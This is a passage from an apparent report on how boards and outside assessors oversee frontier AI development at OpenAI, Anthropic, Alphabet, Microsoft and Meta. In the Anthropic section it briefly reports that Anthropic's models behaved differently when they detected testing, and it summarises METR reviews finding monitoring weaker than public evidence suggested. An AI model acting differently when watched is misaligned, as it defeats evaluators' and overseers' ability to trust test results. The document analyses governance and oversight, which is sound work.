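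The assessors can see much that outsiders normally cannot, including unreleased models and training records. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each Transluce researcher in advance, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried engineer is unlikely to speak freely.

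OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program fell short of Altman's promise. Keeping that promise was the first recommendation of the three dismissed employees, and the program met it only partly at best.

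**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually limit how soon people can move between an assessor and the company it assesses. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cited a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. He thought Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work.

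Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo accepted similar redaction requests on the condition that OpenAI not make them merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Both organizations can tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential to the arrangement.

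If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, and if that is not enough, it can approach the committee directly. The committee can therefore hear about an obstacle from someone whose career does not depend on OpenAI's managers.

### Whom the assessors report to

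Goodfire mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, so its work as an assessor is closer to technical help for management than to a check on it. But Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings. The committee may be the only group outside management that receives the results on internal-only models, because Transluce cannot publish them. An internal-only model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so those results could be the most valuable part of the findings.

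OpenAI's committee has much less control over Transluce than an audit committee has over the outside auditor it hires. Under Transluce's terms, the committee receives the findings and can hear complaints, while OpenAI screens the researchers and controls what they see. Managers cannot easily soften a report that goes to the committee in full, but they can keep the researchers from examining an embarrassing system.

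The committee could strengthen its position by choosing the next assessors and telling them what to examine. It could start with the fuller assessment that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027, since they have not settled the details. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If Transluce appeals a refusal to the committee, its report could give the public a rare view of how the members handle a disagreement with management.

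## Anthropic: a safety and risk committee beside a trust that elects directors

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, has a safety and risk committee of two directors. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the directors but do not sit on the board. Many details of both bodies became public only in the fall of 2026, when Anthropic sold shares on the stock market and had to describe its governance to investors.

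### The board and its committees

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had closed, after investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each.

The board has seven seats. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, holds one, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's October filing, the members of the safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House.

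Neither Narasimhan nor Liddell works for Anthropic. Anthropic credits Narasimhan with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. A drug company usually cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has accepted the evidence for it, so he has long experience of holding back a valuable product while the data come in. But neither man has a background in AI research, so they need staff or outside experts to tell them whether a test report leaves something out. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, has two AI researchers, Kolter and Christiano.

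A committee of two can also get stuck easily. Delaware's default quorum is a majority of the members, which here means both. If one is unreachable on the day of a decision, the other cannot act alone unless the company has set a lower quorum. If they disagree, there is no third member to break the tie.

Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq would normally expect independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is a controlled company because the trust elects a majority of the board. This is a little odd, since Anthropic describes the trust as independent of management, yet the trust's voting power allows Amodei, an executive, to help choose directors.

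The exemption does not cover the audit committee, which will need at least three members and cannot include either of the Amodeis. In early October the board had only four directors who were not executives: Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected. At least one of them would therefore have to serve on both the audit committee and the safety and risk committee.

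Because Anthropic listed on Nasdaq, it also does not have to follow the New York Stock Exchange's rules on internal audit and on discussing risk policy, although it can choose to.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust is a shareholder, not a board committee, and under Delaware law it could not be one because its trustees are not directors. Anthropic created a special class of stock for it, Class T, at the end of a fundraising round in 2023. The trust now holds one Class T share, which it cannot sell and which gives it no claim on profits. The trust's power to elect directors grew in stages, and since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of the seven.

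Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed the four trustees in office at the time of the October filing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organization.
- Richard Fontaine is the chief executive of a think tank on defense and security, the Center for a New American Security.
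- Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Nobel laureate in economics.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security.

A fifth position was vacant. Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO*, citing the final prospectus, that the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. These rules let a group of trustees keep its character, good or bad, for a long time. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, so the founders' choices could shape the trust long after the founders have left.

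The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and its effects on society. They hold no equity in the company. When it announced Bernanke's appointment in July, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

The trust's check on management is mostly indirect. Suppose the trustees think management is about to release a dangerous model. They can give their opinion to Dario Amodei, who is free to reject it. They can also speak to the directors they elected, but those directors do not have to follow the trustees' instructions. The directors must weigh profit against the company's public purpose themselves, and may disagree with the trustees. The trust could then replace them, but the model might already be in use by then.

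In the post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted that under the charter in force before the offering, Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking a few major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust could then ask its directors to vote against them.

### The seventh seat

The trust elects four directors but can freely choose only three of them. Ortutay (2026) explained in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust nominates the fourth, but the nominating committee must consent before that person can join or leave the board. She expected the founders to control that committee. Other shareholders elect the remaining three directors, and the founders have a majority of those votes.

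In a dispute between the trust and the founders, the board could therefore split three to three, and the director in the shared seat would decide. Neither side could fill that seat alone, because the appointment needs the agreement of both the trust and the nominating committee. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the board would have to go to the effort of removing directors, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

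The trust has also been slow to use its power. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty on October 7, when loops described the board. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could ordinarily break a tie. He therefore had the deciding vote in any even split for more than four months, although the trust had the right to a majority of the board. Such a vacancy can weaken outside control as much as a flaw in the charter, and the trustees could have filled it.

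### Founders, employees and five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and each carries different rights.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, with a single share | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
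| N | Strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with a single share | Election and removal of the trust's directors | No |

The Class F share lets the founders elect three directors and win almost any other shareholder vote, no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. They would keep this power even if they gave away nearly all their own stock. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

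At that point, Anthropic plans to divide its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for a new investor to take control quickly. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would probably have the most power in the company. For now, it shares control with the people who run the business.

Employees have a smaller role because their Class E shares carry votes only on "certain limited matters", according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust keeps its power only while at least one of those groups is willing to leave it in place.

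One argument for giving employees such a vote is that it makes the power they already have visible and ties it to agreed rules. OpenAI's staff forced the return of a dismissed chief executive in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's staff could do something similar whatever its charter said. A vote may also protect the company from trustees who make a serious mistake. But Anthropic's employees normally work for the founders, and many own stock whose value depends on the next product, so they are a poor substitute for an independent check in a dispute about whether to delay a product.

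### A release under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and two rivals adopted similar frameworks within months. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes how the current policy and the IPO filing divide decisions about a model.

Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a staff group that tests models for dangerous abilities, studies whether the new model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The company then decides case by case whether to release the model, delay it, limit who can use it or keep it from general use. In the spring of 2026 it gave only selected users access to its Mythos model. The founders later told investors that the company had held back its most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial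 revenue and ceding ground to competitors".

Anthropic puts its broader argument for going ahead in a risk report. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a group of models, some of them unreleased, rather than a single launch. One long section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at causing harm in secret, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much damage, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have escaped notice. If those judgments are wrong, monitoring and other safeguards may still prevent a catastrophe, although Anthropic rates this as only "somewhat likely" in the worst case.

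The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether such a report is adequate. They also make the final decision on the plans for development or release that follow from it. This part of the process resembles OpenAI's, where the chief executive decides after hearing from an internal group.

Anthropic may sometimes argue that a release adds little danger because other developers have already created the same risk. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on that argument, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Either body can stop the plan by refusing, so the trust's role in these cases goes beyond electing directors and giving advice.

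The rule addresses a weakness in safety frameworks, which is that developers can be tempted to excuse weaker safeguards by pointing to their rivals. If they all did, the whole industry could become steadily less careful. OpenAI's framework lets management decide whether a rival's conduct justifies weaker safeguards, while Anthropic requires managers to persuade two other bodies, one of which has no financial stake in the company.

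But someone first has to decide that a report relies "heavily" on other developers' risks. Suppose a model can help a moderately skilled chemist make a toxic agent. Managers could argue that a competitor's model already gives the same help, in which case the board and the trust would have to vote. They could instead argue that Anthropic's filters will block most dangerous requests, and mention the competitor only in passing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could then approve the release themselves, even if the filters were mediocre and the competitor's model was the real reason they found the release acceptable.

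Sharma asked who makes sure Anthropic has obtained the required approvals before it proceeds, and how it would resolve a disagreement among management, the board and the trust. The answers matter because the approval rule comes from a company policy, which is much easier to change than the charter that gives the trust its right to elect directors. Anthropic revises its policy fairly often, and the August report lists several changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that automates AI research.

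### What remains for the safety and risk committee

The policy assigns decisions to management, the full board and the trust, but none to the safety and risk committee. Citing the filing, Sharma reported only that the committee helps oversee the safety and security of models. Based on that description, it can receive reports, ask questions and make recommendations, but it cannot hold back a release by itself. OpenAI's committee has a much clearer power to do so.

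*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that management defer to the board. The directors could insist on such a requirement, or pass a resolution giving the safety and risk committee the power to approve releases.

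Even without new powers, the committee could usefully check what the other bodies don't. It could read every risk report before the chief executive accepts it and check whether managers have correctly judged how far the argument relies on other developers. If managers have worded the case to avoid a vote, two directors who have read the full report are well placed to notice and could ask the whole board to take up the matter.

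The committee could also look at models that Anthropic uses only internally. The August report describes a review before staff start using a new model, and much of its discussion of misalignment is about harm that could begin inside the company. A committee that waited for a public launch would see these risks late, as the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI showed.

### METR's reviews and what directors can learn from them

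METR, one of the groups that now assess models from inside OpenAI, has reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on October 20. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

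Despite the overall verdict, that distinction should leave a director more worried than reassured. Anthropic is working to make each new model more capable than the last, so limited ability will provide less protection and the safety argument will depend more on the safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

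METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Directors who read the internal version would have had the same evidence, but a committee that saw only a summary might have been misled as the public was. Silicon Valley Bank's directors had a similar problem with their interest rate figures.

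METR's review also had limits as a source of assurance. The reviewers described it as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic had the right to redact it or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments. But an outside auditor does not need a client's permission to give an unfavorable opinion. Because a company with a veto could block critical reviews, a series of favorable ones would be less informative than a published critical review like this one.

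The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published on November 5 and had better terms. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. The company could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research by July 15, the date the assessment covered.

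An early warning threshold is useful only if people learn promptly that a model may have crossed it. METR's finding came almost four months after the date it concerned. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research between one risk report and the next, so directors would need to see the results under both versions.

The committee has other reasons to ask for independent checks. In *Berkeley Law professor*, a Fortune article, the law professor Gadinis (2026) identified monitoring as the weakest part of Anthropic's governance and pointed to warnings in the company's filing. Anthropic's models have behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested. Its monitoring does not cover every use of them. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so the company could lose sight of how its own processes work. The August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment,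 which may catch errors but cannot give directors an opinion from outside the company.

### The training delay of November 2026

Dario Amodei announced in his November 30 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse had improved.

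Amodei announced the delay on the company's behalf. It is unclear whether he made the decision himself, the board voted on it or the trustees pressed for it, and what part, if any, the safety and risk committee played. Management may not have needed anyone's permission. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on development plans, and the requirement for a vote by the board and the trust applies to certain arguments for going ahead.

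Outsiders can learn something about the company's leaders from the delay. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had taken the share filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow its work on its own and would wait for the whole industry to act. Anthropic then slowed one important project on its own, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. The effect may be small, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

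It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's checks on management. A chief executive's choice to wait does not show what would happen if directors told him to wait and he disagreed. OpenAI's committee has at least formally requested delays, by Kolter's account. The known examples of restraint at Anthropic, including the decision to hold back Mythos, fit how the company describes itself, but they do not show whether the committee or the trust would have forced the same outcome.

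### Critics and the company's replies

**The trustees' expertise.** Anthropic told investors that it intends the trust to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Of the four trustees in office in October, none had made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trust had more technical knowledge at the start, when its five trustees included Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

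The company defends its choices by pointing to the trustees' judgment and wide experience. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", and that Shah cited his leadership of large scientific projects. These are good qualities in someone who chooses directors, and a trustee can recognize a director who is too close to management without understanding how a model works. But the trust must also vote on some risk reports, and a group that includes an economist, a physicist and two heads of policy and health organizations would need expert help to do that. The trustees could easily improve matters by appointing someone with relevant expertise to the vacant fifth seat.

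Trustees own no Anthropic stock, which protects them from one conflict of interest, but they can have other ties to the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, but other trustees now know that such a move is possible. A rule requiring former trustees to wait a year or two before joining the company would reduce trustees' temptation to please its managers.

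Stubbs has a weaker connection to Anthropic. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reported that, as an adviser to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, he had helped secure access to several leading AI models, including Claude. He left that role shortly before he joined the trust but stayed on the faculty's generative AI committee. Dealing with Anthropic as a customer does not make him dependent on it, and may have taught him something about its product.

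The concern that the founders helped choose the first trustees is harder to dismiss. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement might help preserve Anthropic's mission but could also raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people for such consequential work "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

**Founder control.** Anthropic told prospective investors that Class A shareholders generally could not affect the outcome of any shareholder vote. It justifies the founders' control by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That is a reasonable answer to the fear that investors will demand faster releases, but it does not help if the founders themselves want to move too fast. The trust is then the main check, but there are four board seats it cannot freely fill, and the founders control three of them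 and have a say over the fourth.

Anthropic could reply that it divides control deliberately, because trustees with complete power might lack the knowledge to run an AI company, and founders with complete power would answer to nobody. Splitting the board between them forces each side to persuade someone else. But an even split favors whoever is already running the business, because a launch that nobody stops will usually go ahead.

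Anthropic published the trust agreement with its October filing, after years in which the terms were not public. According to Sharma, the company, the voting trustees and the holder of the founders' share can enforce it. Other investors can sue to enforce it only if they hold at least 10 percent of a defined group of voting shares, have held them for at least a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit.

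The 10 percent test is extremely hard to meet at a company of Anthropic's size. The company put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of its stock, in a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. About a third of all shares belong to that fund, Amazon and Google and carry no general vote. If the test covers nearly all the Class A shares, 10 percent could be worth some $90 billion at the offering price, about as much as investors bought in the public offering. A pension fund that believed the trust had stopped doing its job could not realistically meet the test alone, and users and members of the public have no right to try.

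Section 367 of Delaware's corporate statute also lets shareholders who hold $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's shares sue over whether its directors have balanced the interests they are supposed to consider. Such a lawsuit would concern the directors' choices and would not force the trustees to act. By comparison, two state attorneys general can go to court over OpenAI's commitments without owning shares.

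**Pressure from the stock market.** NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported critics' view that going public would test Anthropic's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success. Dario Amodei said at the opening of trading that "an obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but a falling share price can hurt employees who own stock and make raising money more expensive.

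Sharma suggested that a board should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Anthropic's directors would find it hard to argue that the company could not afford such a delay. Zinner reported that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, would fall due in the year after September 30. If the payments were spread evenly, about $17 billion would fall due in 90 days, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. It would also keep earning money from its existing models.

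## Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta: AI risk inside existing committees

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta develop advanced AI models, but none has a board committee devoted to AI safety. Their directors oversee AI through the full board or through committees that also deal with matters such as accounting, privacy or the environment. These committees have secure legal standing and good access to information. They also have long agendas, and their members mostly come from finance and business.

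### Alphabet's new risk committee

Alphabet, the parent company of Google and its AI lab Google DeepMind, created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, originally because of a lawsuit rather than AI. Shareholders had sued the directors for allegedly allowing Google to break antitrust law, and Alphabet settled by promising to spend $500 million over ten years and reorganize its compliance work. SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), a letter to shareholders from a Canadian investor group, explains that the settlement split oversight of legal and regulatory risk between the audit committee and the new committee.

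Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* contains the charter of the new committee, which helps the board oversee the company's "principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks". The charter does not mention AI. The committee must meet at least four times a year. It can investigate any matter it thinks necessary, with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees, and can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. But like Boeing's safety committee, it has no power to stop a product, and the board can remove its members at any time.

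Alphabet's risk and audit committees have the same three members. Roger Ferguson, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, chairs both. Robin Washington is president and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce, and also chairs Alphabet's compensation committee. Marty Chávez, a former finance chief of Goldman Sachs, has a degree in computer science, but none of the three has a background in AI safety. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the audit committee met 13 times in 2025, the full board eight times and the new risk committee once.

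Alphabet has more scientific knowledge elsewhere on its board. Its chair, John Hennessy, won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, and Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, uses AI to design enzymes. Both sit on the nominating committee, but they can attend the risk committee's meetings, which are open to all directors.

It is unclear how much responsibility Alphabet's risk committee has for AI. Its charter excludes any risk that the board or another committee oversees directly. Alphabet told shareholders in 2026 that the full board oversees the risks of developing and deploying AI, and that the risk committee helps with AI-related risks "as needed". Neither document says who decides when that help is needed. If a model failed a safety test, the risk committee could reasonably think the full board was dealing with it, while the other directors assumed the risk committee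 was.

Alphabet used to give a committee a more visible role in AI oversight. Alphabet (2024) said that regular reports from its Audit and Compliance Committee, along with updates from senior management, kept the board involved in AI strategy and emerging issues. The purpose section of Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter* now focuses on accounts, auditors and financial matters.

### Google DeepMind's safety councils

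Google makes decisions about particular models well below the board. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Staff also set alert thresholds meant to warn them before a model reaches one.

Under the version of the framework published in February 2025, staff respond to an alert by preparing a plan, which the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must review and approve. If a model reaches a critical level, one of these bodies must also accept the safety case before general release. The framework gave three examples, all of them management committees:

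- **The AGI Safety Council** studies risks from very capable AI and periodically reviews how DeepMind applies the framework. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, leads it.
- **The Responsibility and Safety Council** checks research and products against Google's AI principles. In 2025 its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led its work on responsibility.
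- **The Trust & Compliance Council** belongs to Google as a whole. Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer, is one of its co-chairs.

On paper, these councils have more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise the chief executive, because they can hold up DeepMind releases that need their approval. But the words "appropriate" and "such as" let management choose which council decides, and the framework did not cover what happens if the councils disagree or a chief executive wants to overrule them. The councils' leaders are all executives whose careers depend on the company.

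The 2025 framework did not require anyone to send a response plan or safety case to Alphabet's board. Alphabet mentioned internal committees on AI risk that "include members of Google's senior management and our Board", but did not name the directors or describe their role. The phrase might refer only to Sundar Pichai, who is both chief executive and a director.

The councils understand the technology much better than the risk committee does, but they lack its independence. Under its existing charter, the risk committee could combine their expertise with its independence by requiring the councils to send it every response plan and to report any disagreement among their members.

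### DeepMind's attempts to win independence

DeepMind's founders wanted outside oversight long before these councils existed. When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but Google never published the members' names or decisions.

The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered structures used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work.

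DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse to sell. Afterward, Google owned the company and paid for its computing power, and any independent body, including the promised ethics board, needed Google's consent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more secure because its right to elect directors is in the company's charter.

### Microsoft's committee for social and public policy

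The charter of Microsoft's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee covers responsible AI, according to SHARE. Microsoft describes the committee's area more generally as environmental sustainability and corporate social responsibility. Microsoft's *Board Committees* has listed Penny Pritzker, a former US commerce secretary, as the committee's chair and describes the company's committee members as independent.

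An explicit duty makes it harder for directors to claim that AI was someone else's job. But companies use "responsible AI" to cover fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety, so a committee could fulfill this duty by discussing bias in hiring software without asking whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks.

The committee also has no clear place in release decisions. Microsoft's safety framework, published in February 2025, gave the final decision on deploying a high-risk model to executive officers or people they choose. OpenAI's framework is similar, but Microsoft has no equivalent of the agreement that lets OpenAI's committee halt a release.

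Recent changes to Microsoft's board have added little expertise in AI safety. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that Carmine Di Sibio, a former chief executive of the accounting firm EY, would join the audit committee. In June, Microsoft (2026) disclosed that Reid Hoffman, a technology investor and former OpenAI director, would not stand for re-election.

### Meta's two committees

In June 2025, Meta replaced two board committees, one on audit and risk and the other on privacy and product compliance, with an Audit & Privacy Committee and a Risk & Strategy Committee.

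At Meta, the Audit & Privacy Committee has the clearest responsibility for AI. The *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) directs it to oversee product compliance "in respect of cybersecurity, generative AI, youth health and well being, and integrity". The committee also oversees Meta's accounts, outside auditor, internal audit, taxes, code of conduct and compliance with European law on competition and data.

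This wording is in one respect narrower than that of Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter*, which governed one of the disbanded committees and covered "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation". "Development" could include training and testing a model before it becomes a product. The current clause concerns generative AI in products, so it might not cover a dangerous model that Meta used only internally.

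Meta's Risk & Strategy Committee deals mainly with business strategy. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), it reviews strategic initiatives, including technology and product development, and advises the board on balancing growth against risk. The committee could consider whether a new model was too dangerous to build, but that description doesn't require it to. Its chair is Charles Songhurst, a technology investor, and its other members are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the investor John Arnold and Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship.

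The Audit & Privacy Committee met five times between June and December 2025, while the Risk & Strategy Committee met twice. Nancy Killefer, a former McKinsey partner and Treasury official, chairs the Audit & Privacy Committee. Arnold and eBay's finance chief, Peggy Alford, joined it in May 2026. All three have experience in business or finance, but none has worked in AI safety.

In a letter to shareholders, Meta's lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, described how the board had overseen spending on AI talent, the development of frontier models and the expansion of computing infrastructure. He discussed youth safety separately. He did not say whether the directors had considered the risk that a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon.

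### The privacy committee the FTC required

Meta's oversight of privacy is much more detailed than its oversight of AI because a regulator required it. In 2019 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about control of their personal data. The final order, published in April 2020, required an independent privacy committee on the board. It also required Mark Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company's privacy program complied, and he faced personal penalties if a certification was false.

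Meta wrote the order's requirements into its charter, and the Audit & Privacy Committee now carries them out. These requirements affect who serves on the committee, what its members learn and who checks management's account.

Committee members must meet both the FTC's and Nasdaq's independence standards and be able to understand compliance programs and privacy policies. The full board appoints and removes them, but only on the recommendation of the nominating committee, which consists of independent directors. Zuckerberg therefore needs the nominating committee's agreement, as well as a board majority, to remove a troublesome member. The two committees are not fully separate, since Alford chairs the nominating committee and now also sits on the committee whose members it recommends.

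Every quarter, management must brief the committee on the privacy program, compliance with the order and any new material risks. It must also report on risks it raised earlier that remain unresolved, which makes it harder for a problem to be forgotten after one presentation. Once a year, the committee receives the written program and a review of what management is doing about the main risks.

Management chooses the compliance officers who run the program, but the committee must approve them, and only a majority of the committee can remove them. Silicon Valley Bank, by comparison, had no chief risk officer for months while its risk committee kept meeting.

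An independent assessor examines the program and produces a full assessment every two years. Management proposes the assessor, but the committee can reject its choice. Within the company, only the committee's members can dismiss the assessor. The FTC can also approve or remove the assessor. Under the order, the assessor must do its own sampling and testing and cannot rely mainly on what managers say.

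The assessor meets the committee every quarter, including once without management. After each two-year assessment, the committee asks the assessor in private about any difficulties with management, then reviews management's plan to fix the problems. Transluce has a weaker position at OpenAI because managers there control its access.

The charter has an unusual disclaimer that it does not "establish by its own force any legally binding obligations". This matters little for privacy, because the FTC's order is binding regardless of the charter. The disclaimer matters more for generative AI, because no such order covers it and Meta's board could delete the AI clause at any time.

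#### What the order achieved

Meta said in January 2025 that it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy program since 2019. The spending suggests that the order changed the company's priorities, but it is a poor measure of privacy, and new European laws would have required some of it anyway.

In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of violating the order, citing the assessor's finding of several gaps and weaknesses in the program. Meta contested the accusations and went to court to stop the agency from changing the order. If the FTC was right, the privacy committee had failed to secure full compliance after three years. But the assessor had found the weaknesses and the FTC had learned of them, as the arrangement was designed to ensure.

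The FTC's proposed changes would have gone much further, barring Meta from launching a new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program fully complied with the order. The assessor would have moved from the first level of power, being informed, to a right of approval that neither management nor the board could override.

There is no good way to isolate the committee's effect, because the order introduced the committee, the assessor, the certifications and the threat of further penalties together, and Meta is only one company. Even so, the order is a practical model for AI safety because most of its terms would need little change. A regulator could require quarterly briefings on dangerous capabilities, committee approval of the head of safety, and regular private meetings between directors and an outside evaluator. The standard of assessment would be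 the hardest part to copy, because methods for assessing privacy programs are more established than tests for a model's intentions.

### The argument over Alphabet's charter

In a 2026 shareholder resolution, Proposal 12, SHARE and other investors asked Alphabet to amend its audit committee's charter so that the committee would formally oversee "the responsible development and deployment" of AI and its risks to human rights. The committee would also discuss important AI policies and regulatory risks with the full board.

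SHARE argued that splitting AI oversight among the full board and several committees, without naming AI in any charter, made it hard to hold anyone responsible. It also objected that Alphabet had removed language on civil and human rights from the audit committee's charter in October 2025. Earlier that year, Google had dropped a public commitment not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Shareholders could not tell whether the directors had known about that decision.

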